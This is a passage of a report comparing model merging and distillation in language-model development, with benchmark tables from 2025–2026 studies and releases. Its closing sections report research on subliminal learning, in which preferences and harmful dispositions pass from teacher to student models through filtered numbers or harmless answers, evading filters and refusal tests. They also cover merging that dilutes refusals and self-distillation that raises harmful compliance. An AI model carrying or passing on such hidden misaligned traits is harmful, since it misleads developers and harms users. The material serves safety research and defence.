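The most systematic evidence on this comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and programming from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then tested 10,866 merged models and found that one formula described the average loss well:

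L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, N is the size of the base model, and b is a small constant. L∞(N) is the floor that the loss approaches as specialists are added, and A(N) is the size of the part of the loss that merging can remove.

If b is zero, merging two specialists instead of using one removes half of the removable loss. Adding a third removes another sixth, and adding a ninth removes only another seventy-second. In the measurements, five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave about 90%.

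Merging more specialists lowers the loss for much the same reason that averaging more measurements reduces error. Each specialist's task vector is the average change across specialists plus its own deviation. Averaging k task vectors divides both the variance of the deviations and the extra loss they cause by k. Adding specialists therefore brings the merged model's loss closer to that of the base plus the average change, but not below it. A larger base model lowers this floor. With nine specialists, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights.

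This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that merges get worse as tasks are added, because the two studies measured different things. Yadav, Tam and colleagues compared the merged model with each specialist on that specialist's task, where every added model dilutes the specialist's skill. Wang and colleagues' main comparison averaged the loss over all nine fields, including those the merged specialists had not covered, so each added specialist could cover a missing field. Their specialists also learned from solutions written by the same model, which may have made them easier to combine.

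The formula predicts the average loss over many selections of specialists, not test scores. In tests of two Llama models, scores on ordinary benchmarks rose quickly up to about three specialists and then flattened. A developer can still use the formula to plan, because the losses for one, two and four specialists were enough to predict the rest of the curve closely.

### Models of different sizes

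Two networks of different sizes have no one-to-one match between their weights, so ordinary averaging is impossible. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, tried two simple ways around this:

- **Expand the smaller model.** They copy its weights into a network of the larger size and fill in the rest so that the added parts have almost no effect. For example, extra layers pass their input through unchanged.
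- **Cut down the larger model.** They slice its oversized weight tables to fit and drop the extra layers. This destroys much of what the model could do, so it can only be a minor ingredient.

They then took a weighted average in which one model contributed no more than 5%. These are average scores over 16 benchmarks:

| Ingredients | Smaller model | Larger model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
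| Qwen2.5-14B, expanded, and Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, expanded, and Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, cut down | 54.6% | Not reported | 57.2% |

The gains are uneven. In the first merge, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 78.5% to 82.4%, while the score on competition mathematics fell from 61.8% to 61.4%. Fan and colleagues tried several mixing shares and chose the one that scored best on benchmarks, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

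Some of the gain may also depend little on the other model's knowledge. For Qwen2.5-3B, Fan and colleagues compared merging with adding random noise of a similar size. On school mathematics problems, noise alone raised the score from 65.7% to 68.1%, and merging raised it to 70.3%, so noise accounted for about half the gain. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, noise added 1.4 points, compared with 8.3 for merging.

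Performance collapsed when the smaller share was above roughly 10%. One would expect this if the two models sit in separate regions of low loss with a ridge of higher loss between them, because a small step towards the other model stays in the original region while the midpoint is on the ridge.

### Abilities that the ingredients lack

A merged model can outperform the models it combines on tasks that none of them trained on. Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested their PaLM-2 merges on four such types of task, including working out what a pronoun refers to. The merged models mostly outperformed the base model. For instruction-tuned models with 24 or 64 billion weights, the results kept improving as the researchers added specialist models. With more than six specialists, the merged model beat a single model trained on all eight specialist tasks together. The researchers suspect that averaging removes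 noise from the individual specialists and leaves what is generally useful.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. On six datasets that the specialists had not been trained on, the original T5-Large scored 27.6%, a plain average of its seven specialists' weights scored 30.4%, and the TIES merge scored 40.4%.

Merging can also produce a better starting point for further training. Yadav, Tam and colleagues merged BERT models that had learned seven language tasks, then fine-tuned the result on an eighth. When the eighth task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy reached 80.1%, compared with 66.4% when they fine-tuned the original BERT. Accuracy at recognizing paraphrases was also higher, at 88.0% compared with 81.8%, but on a third task it was lower, at 54.9% compared with 56.3%.

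Merging uses no information from outside the original models, apart from the problems used to choose the settings. It can combine a skill in one model with a skill in another, as in the Japanese mathematics example. But as with distillation, another method has to produce those skills first.

### Merging between rounds of training

If a merged model is a better starting point, a developer can train several copies of it, merge those and start again. WARP, Ramé and colleagues' method at Google DeepMind, does this with reinforcement learning on a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Each round has three stages:

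1. Two copies of the model train separately on the same prompts in different orders. A KL penalty keeps each copy close to a running average of its own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current weights at every step.
2. SLERP merges the two trained copies.
3. The next round starts 30% of the way from the old starting point to the merged model, θ_new = 0.7 · θ_start + 0.3 · θ_merged. This step back preserves more of the knowledge from pretraining.

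They ran five rounds with Gemma 7B and compared its responses with those of Mixtral, a rival open model. The scale runs from −1.5 to +1.5, and a positive score means that Gemma's responses were preferred:

| Training | Score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without merging | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 |
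| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 |

Progress stopped after the third round. Ramé and colleagues shortened the later rounds from 9,000 training steps per copy to 5,000 to save computing power, which may explain part of the slowdown. Extra training may also explain part of the earlier gain, since the copies had trained for 46,000 steps in total by the end of the third round, compared with 9,000 in a standard single run.

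Merging can also happen at every training step. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) modifies each weight update so that it also preserves the abilities of the model that preference training started from.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses merging to stop errors from building up between rounds of training. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed reference model. In the repeated version, the model writes new responses after every round, a reward model ranks them, and the latest model becomes the next reference. If some rankings are wrong, the errors carry over into the new reference and then into later rounds.

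The method instead builds the reference model from a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far. A short training run adjusts only each model's share of the average, favouring mixtures that give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. Another term in the loss keeps the shares from concentrating on a single model.

Fu and Xue tested this on Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged how often the responses were better than those of the model before preference training:

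| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Plain average of earlier models | Same as above | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned shares | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

With merging, performance rose again in the third round instead of declining, but three rounds are too few to show how long the gains would continue. Merging helped less when the labels were worse. Learned merging led by 6.9 points after three rounds (70.8% to 63.9%) when no labels were reversed, but by only 1.1 points when half were. With half the labels reversed, neither method did noticeably better than the model before preference training.

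## How developers use both techniques in released models

Developers' technical reports from 2026 describe using both merging and distillation in released models, usually at different stages. During pretraining, developers merge checkpoints from a single run by averaging their weights. During post-training, they train specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains, then distil them into one general model. Merging the specialists' weights directly seems to be rarer, at least among large developers.

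### Training specialists and joining them

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi set out the pattern in January 2026 for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It works as follows:

1. Engineers fine-tune the pretrained model on a broad set of good answers, which gives them a shared starting checkpoint.
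2. They copy the checkpoint several times and train each copy on one domain, mostly by reinforcement learning. A coding specialist learns from software tests, for example, and a mathematics specialist from checked answers.
3. The student, another copy of the shared checkpoint, answers questions from all the domains.
4. The specialist for each question's domain then acts as the teacher in on-policy distillation.

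A developer who merges weights instead replaces the last two steps with one calculation.

The teacher's advantage comes from extra training, not from a hint as in self-distillation, so the student can't pick up the false confidence of a teacher that has seen the solution.

Developers could instead run a single round of reinforcement learning on all domains at once, but Xiaomi objects that this causes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that with many domains, each batch contains only a few examples from each. If a model is trained on the domains one after another, the result may depend on their order, according to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026).

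Separate specialists also make the work easier to organise, because teams can work in parallel and a failed training run forces only one domain to restart. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) make both points in *MOPD*, a follow-up from Xiaomi and Peking University.

MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the mathematics specialist's 93.9%. It fell furthest short on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where it scored 45.4% and the search specialist scored 51.7%. The student's creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. No specialist was better than the student at creative writing, so its only teacher there was its own earlier version.

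### Releases after MiMo-V2-Flash

DeepSeek adopted the method for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. Its 2025 model, V3.2, already used specialists, followed by a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced that stage. The company says distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with weight merging. Some specialists differ in how long they reason, so one model can offer a quick mode and two slower ones.

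In a government-backed project, the Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialist models as teachers for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion weights. The specialists cover reasoning, agent work such as coding and search, and behaviour such as safety and declining to answer when unsure. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Solar Open 2 on the distillation loss alone, with no reward for correct answers. Upstage accepts that this gives up some chance of surpassing the teachers. The report's evaluation tables cover only finished models, so they don't show how much the distillation step added.

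Developers also use this pattern for smaller models. MNN-Pocket, which has about 0.3 billion weights, learned from specialist models in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Its developers then reduced its numerical precision and used self-distillation to recover the lost performance. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that transfers only the difference between each specialist and the model it started from, the same idea as Direct-OPD. KMed-31B's developers turned to distillation after finding it hard to balance reinforcement learning across several domains.

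Even within one company, developers don't always use distillation. In Nvidia's more recent *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the Super model went through two stages of distillation on 128 nodes of GB200 chips, while the Lightning model skipped it. Some of Super's scores peaked within a few training steps and then fell, so the developers had to trade one skill against another when deciding how long to train.

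### Averaging checkpoints during pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, towards the end of pretraining. This lets the model settle. Checkpoints saved earlier are hard to judge because they look worse than they would after this step. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate and takes almost no computing power.

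Nvidia used such averages to track quality throughout a training run of 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The company found them most useful when the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, was short. The base model it chose for post-training was also a merge.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower merge of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with later checkpoints counting for more. The developers say such merges consistently beat every individual checkpoint. The usual explanation, which Song and Zheng also give, is that averaging finds a flatter part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

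Upstage used merging to recover overall performance that Solar Open 2 lost when the company extended it to handle texts of a million tokens. It merged four checkpoints from that stage, and the merged model had the highest average score of the whole run across more than 50 measures.

The gains from merging are not always worth having. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several kinds of averaging brought small improvements in German but also a trade-off, and the developers released the unmerged checkpoint. Such negative results may well be more common than published reports suggest, since developers have little reason to describe a step they dropped.

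Upstage also copied about 2.3% of Solar Open 2's weights directly from its predecessor, Solar Open 1, and started the rest at random values. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the copied weights cut the training needed to reach a given loss from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion tokens. But the full run used about 12 trillion tokens, so the test covers only the very beginning of training and doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.

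### A Thai finance model made by merging

KBTG Labs, part of the technology group of Thailand's Kasikornbank, built a small model by merging alone. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) describes an equal average of the weights of three 8-billion-parameter models that descend from the same base model. They were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a version trained further on 63 billion tokens of Thai text, and a version fine-tuned on finance. The merge can run on a computer without a GPU.

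These are the scores in reasoning mode:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Merged with the Thai model | Merged with the Thai and finance models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai school exam, grade 9 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 77.9% |
| Thai school exam, grade 12 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Chartered financial analyst questions | 80.6% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Thai investment consultant exam | 60.0% | 72.0% | 84.0% |

The large gain in the last row comes from an exam with only 25 questions, where the score rose from 15 right answers to 21. The financial analyst test gives a better estimate because it has 1,032 questions. The results leave out the finance specialist's own scores, so they don't show how much of its skill the merged model kept.

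Safety results were mixed. Given explicit safety instructions, the three-way merge refused 94.7% of potentially harmful requests when answering directly, compared with 85.3% for Qwen3-8B. In reasoning mode, the merge refused slightly fewer than Qwen3-8B, 79.4% compared with 81.0%.

### Merging and distillation compared

The most direct comparison comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained three specialists from one checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B and joined them in different ways. The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three domains:

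| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on each domain in turn | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 82% |
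| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 53.7% | 71.3% | 39.6% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

Distillation came first overall, narrowly ahead of task arithmetic. It led by less than two points in mathematics and software engineering, and trailed by about one point in instruction following. The software engineering result comes from a single attempt at each task. Merging can therefore recover most of the specialists' gains without further training if the recipe is good, but a poor recipe lost two thirds of them.

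Both methods require training the specialists first, which takes most of the work. Ma and colleagues note that distillation matched the specialists' level in instruction following after about 25,000 answers, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more to come close. But the instruction-following specialist had already trained on about 175,000 answers, so the whole process was no more efficient.

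Once the specialists are trained, merging them takes almost no compute, while distillation needs enough hardware to run the student and its teachers. Upstage could not fit twelve teachers of 250 billion weights each on its GPUs at once, so it kept one on the GPUs and the rest in ordinary memory. It also grouped the questions by domain so that it seldom had to swap teachers. DeepSeek likewise loads teachers from central storage as needed. Only one teacher scores each of the student's answers, so adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of scoring.

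Distillation can also lose much of what a specialist knows. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distilled several specialists into one student, using Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it picked up little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The cause seems to be that feedback on instruction following had too much influence on the shared weights. Scaling each domain's feedback by how much it varied raised the average score at every size.

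*Open-MOPD* (2026) gives further reasons for such imbalances. Domains with longer answers contribute more tokens to the loss, and some specialists differ from the student more than others do.

Ordinary merging requires models of the same design, and in practice they must also come from the same base model. Distillation in principle requires only a shared vocabulary, so that teacher and student assign probabilities to the same tokens. Specialist models trained from one base meet both requirements, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) points out for models that handle images and text.

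Distillation works better when the teacher and student share an origin. Ma and colleagues replaced their teacher, a mathematics specialist, with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The student's mathematics score ended at 48.6%, lower than it started. With a second version of the loss, which uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the score fell below 1%. At the start, the larger model's probabilities were nearly five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, so the larger model assigned low probability to much of what the student wrote.

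Nvidia had a milder form of this problem, because different teams had fine-tuned the teachers and the student on different data. It therefore added a warm-up, briefly fine-tuning the student on examples from the teacher's training data. On GDPval, a test of office work, distillation raised the student's score from 28.9% to 35.3% without the warm-up and to 46.7% with it. Similar preparation may also help explain why Thinking Machines succeeded with a separate teacher, since its student had already learned from 400,000 worked solutions.

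### What a second round adds

Xiaomi suggests that the method can be repeated, with the finished student as the starting point for better specialists, which then teach a better student. The company calls this a "self-reinforcing improvement cycle". Two developers have published results from a second round.

Nvidia trained more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra and distilled them in two rounds. In the second, it trained some new specialists from the improved student and reused the earlier ones:

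| Test | Before distillation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
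| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| Average of all eleven tests reported | 57.8 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 69.8 |

The first round added 8.1 points on average and the second added 1.2. On command-line tasks the student overtook its specialist, which Nvidia attributes to skills learned from the office-work teacher. On the expert questions it closed only a sixth of the gap. The reasoning specialist had learned to answer these partly from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student never saw those solutions. In distillation the teachers only grade what the student writes, so it is a poor way to pass on knowledge that the student would not express by itself.

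Ma and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained their mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student. The first round had closed 94% of the original gap, and the second brought this to 99%. The new specialists reached 103%, so they were only slightly better than the old ones.

In both cases the second round helped, but much less than the first. Neither case is quite a fair test of compounding, because the second rounds involved less new training. Still, the results look more like a one-time gain followed by some further improvement than a cycle in which each round makes the next round's gain larger.

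### What closed companies do not disclose

Nearly all this evidence comes from developers that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable details about how they train their leading models, such as how many specialists they use, which models act as teachers, or whether the final weights are an average. Outsiders can't work this out from the product, because a merged model has the same size and speed as the models it was made from. For example, Google DeepMind researchers developed WARP, but that doesn't establish whether the Gemini models use it.

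It is impossible to say what share of the industry uses these techniques, because even the simplest case, distilling a large model into a smaller one, requires guesswork. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, inferred from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. The techniques are common among developers of open models, and the leading companies have probably at least tried them.

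### Whether followers gain more than leaders

A technique narrows the gap between companies only if it helps those behind more than those ahead. According to Epoch AI, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally. The actual gap is about that large, as Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

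Epoch AI's analysis is about distillation from a rival's model, usually by fine-tuning on text generated by that model. This favours followers, since a leader has no stronger model to copy. It can also require little training. About four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 32-billion-weight version scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the 1.5-billion-weight version scored only 28.9%.

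Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. On one mathematics test, the distilled models matched others that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but on difficult science questions the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distilling rivals' models shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Leading developers can also keep their strongest models private, and those behind them still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

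Nvidia trained its reasoning specialist on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions and then did some further reinforcement learning. The specialist's score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 68.9% to 85.4%, level with DeepSeek's model at its "high" reasoning setting. Transferring skills learned this way to the general model was much harder, as the results on the expert questions show.

Self-distillation and merging do not inherently favour followers in this way, because a leader can distil or merge its own specialists just as well. Small developers can benefit from published recipes and from merging, which takes little computing power, as KBTG Labs did. But the specialists' skills mostly come from reinforcement learning, and a company with more computing power can train more specialists from a stronger base model. Even with published methods to copy, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more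 computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

These two techniques therefore probably do little to change how developers rank against each other. Epoch AI found that open models' lag behind the frontier stayed roughly constant up to April 2026, though most of the models described here came out after that.

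## Traits and faults that pass unseen to a successor

A successor can inherit preferences, habits and harmful dispositions, as well as skills, from the model that trained it. These traits can pass on even when nobody can find a trace of them in the training data. Developers compare training methods mainly by scores on mathematics, coding and similar tests, which would not reveal them.

### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

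Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. A teacher model gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
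4. The student, a copy of the same model without the special prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In Nief and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B with its standard system prompt, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for some animals.

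Harmful dispositions can pass in the same way. Here, a misaligned model is one that gives harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that students in the original study became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

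Cloud and colleagues' students mostly failed to pick up the trait from a teacher with a different base model, so the numbers do not seem to be a code that works on every model. Order also matters in at least some models, since shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference when random numbers drawn at the same frequencies replaced the teacher's.

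### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. As Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, measured by the teacher's training loss.

One gradient step shows why. Suppose the teacher learned to like owls by changing its weights by a small amount d, in the direction that most quickly reduces its "owl loss". On an unrelated input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student starts from the old weights and takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate of η, that step is ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

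d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, the student's owl loss falls or stays the same, even if the input is unrelated to owls.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output on some input is three times the first plus the second. Changing the teacher's weights by +0.1 and −0.2 raises its output by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student then changes its weights by +0.03 and +0.01. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two changes is still positive, at 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001.

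If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with the owl training, so closing that difference won't necessarily move the student in the teacher's direction.

The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student was trained on random noise to match just the teacher's three extra outputs, yet it then recognised 55.3% of real digits, compared with about 10% by chance. On 78% of training steps, the imitation update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but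 the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

Self-distillation meets the theorem's main condition because the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Specialists like Xiaomi's also meet it, because they share a starting checkpoint with the student. This shared origin helps distillation work, but it also makes it easier for unwanted traits to pass to the student. The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas in the simplest form of self-distillation only its prompt differs. The animal experiments show that such a teacher can also pass on a trait.

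### When transmission fails

Subliminal learning is often fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model, though Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found no effect for dolphins in Qwen2.5-7B and no effect at all in Llama 3.1.

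The trait may also appear mainly under the conditions the student was trained in. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had trained with. This makes the trait less of a problem in practice but easier for a test to miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait would miss it.

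Transmission is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can happen without one. Tang and colleagues found that when both came from the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. With on-policy distillation, the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

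### Harmful dispositions in harmless answers

On-policy distillation might seem safer because the student writes all the text itself. Askin and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B models to give harmful answers in medicine or sport, then using them as teachers for the original model. The teachers gave harmful but coherent answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original. These are the students' rates:

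| Training method | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Misalignment passed from teacher to student even through mathematics, though much more weakly. Askin and colleagues also deleted any misaligned answers the student wrote before it trained on them. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers but did not reduce the misalignment, so the teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to pass it on.

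Harmful dispositions can also pass between models from different developers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more likely to risk harming people to reach a goal and one less likely. Both versions answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and students built on other base models were then trained only on the correct answers. When the students had to choose between a business goal and avoiding harm, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 31% of the time after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 59% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%.

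Two standard tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests showed no consistent difference between these students, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the change. The effect also varied by teacher, and was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model instead of Qwen3-32B.

### Filters and other defences

Filters rely on visible signs of a trait, so they do little when the training text contains none. Tang and Yen found that their two teachers would have made different choices at about 2% of the tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training narrowed the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 points and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. A gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers. Later preference training made the students safer, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than those taught by an ordinary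 one.

The most promising general defence is probably "liminal training", which penalises the student for moving away from its starting model. The penalty is strongest at the beginning and then fades, so the student can still learn the task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five models with up to 8 billion weights. When the training data was written reasoning, the method cut the average increase in the animal preference from 3.32 to 0.85 points and reduced the gain in mathematics only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. However, Llama-3-8B's gain in mathematics fell by 7.3 points.

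Liminal training barely helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, where the student still reached 49.0%. It slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. It also can't remove a fault that is already in the starting model.

Developers can do more if they know which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer of a trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. Removing that direction while the teacher generates the data stops nearly all the transfer. Askin and colleagues also brought misaligned students almost back to normal by training them with an aligned teacher on ordinary prompts.

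### Safety in merged models

Merging can weaken safety by diluting it. Suppose a developer averages a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests with three specialists that have not. The merged model keeps only a quarter of the change in weights that taught the first model to refuse, which may not be enough to make it refuse.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this by merging Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B each with its base model, which had not gone through the same post-training. As the base model's share rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to about the base models' level of 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Merging therefore made the models less restrained but did not seem to give them new dangerous knowledge.

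A 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites that study and reports an experiment that merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to recognise harmful requests and one to refuse them. The tendency to refuse overwrote the ability to recognise harm, even though the two sets of weight changes were nearly at right angles and so did not directly oppose each other. A merged model that refuses often may therefore still judge requests badly.

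Some merging methods are designed to preserve safety. LED-Merging, for example, identifies the neurons that matter most for safety or for a skill, and keeps conflicting changes to them apart. Song and Zheng say that DARE, which drops changes at random, may also reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour. They recommend checking whether a merged model is equally safe at different levels of capability, because an average safety score can hide differences. As a simple precaution, developers can include refusals in the tests they use to choose a merging recipe.

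### Faults that build up over many successors

Testing each successor only against its predecessor can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and each successor refuses two percentage points fewer. On a 440-question test, the standard error of the difference between two successive models is about two points, so each decline looks like noise. After ten generations the refusal rate is 70%, and a comparison with the first model easily shows the drop. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking such drift over repeated rounds of improvement, though its experiments revise a model's answers without retraining the model.

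Hidden traits can weaken as they pass from one model to the next. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to like owls, then passed the preference through ten generations using only numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% by the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still showed the trait. When the researchers added the difference in activations to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers without the system prompt.

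In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a fault that did grow. They used 20 harmful requests that their models initially refused or answered safely. In each round of self-distillation, the teacher saw an extra remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", that the student did not see. The updated student then became the next teacher.

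When the remark was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B. When the student wrote the answers, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%. The models' performance on mathematics and instruction following did not suffer, so ability tests would not have revealed the problem. The increase was larger in bigger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion weights.

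This probably happens because each remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, which strongly affect whether the model refuses, and repeated training amplifies the change. Vo and colleagues, by contrast, restarted every generation from the same original model, which probably stopped changes from adding up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment is far from normal practice. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, though specially selected ones did, and they have not tested whether it happens when self-distillation is improving a useful skill.

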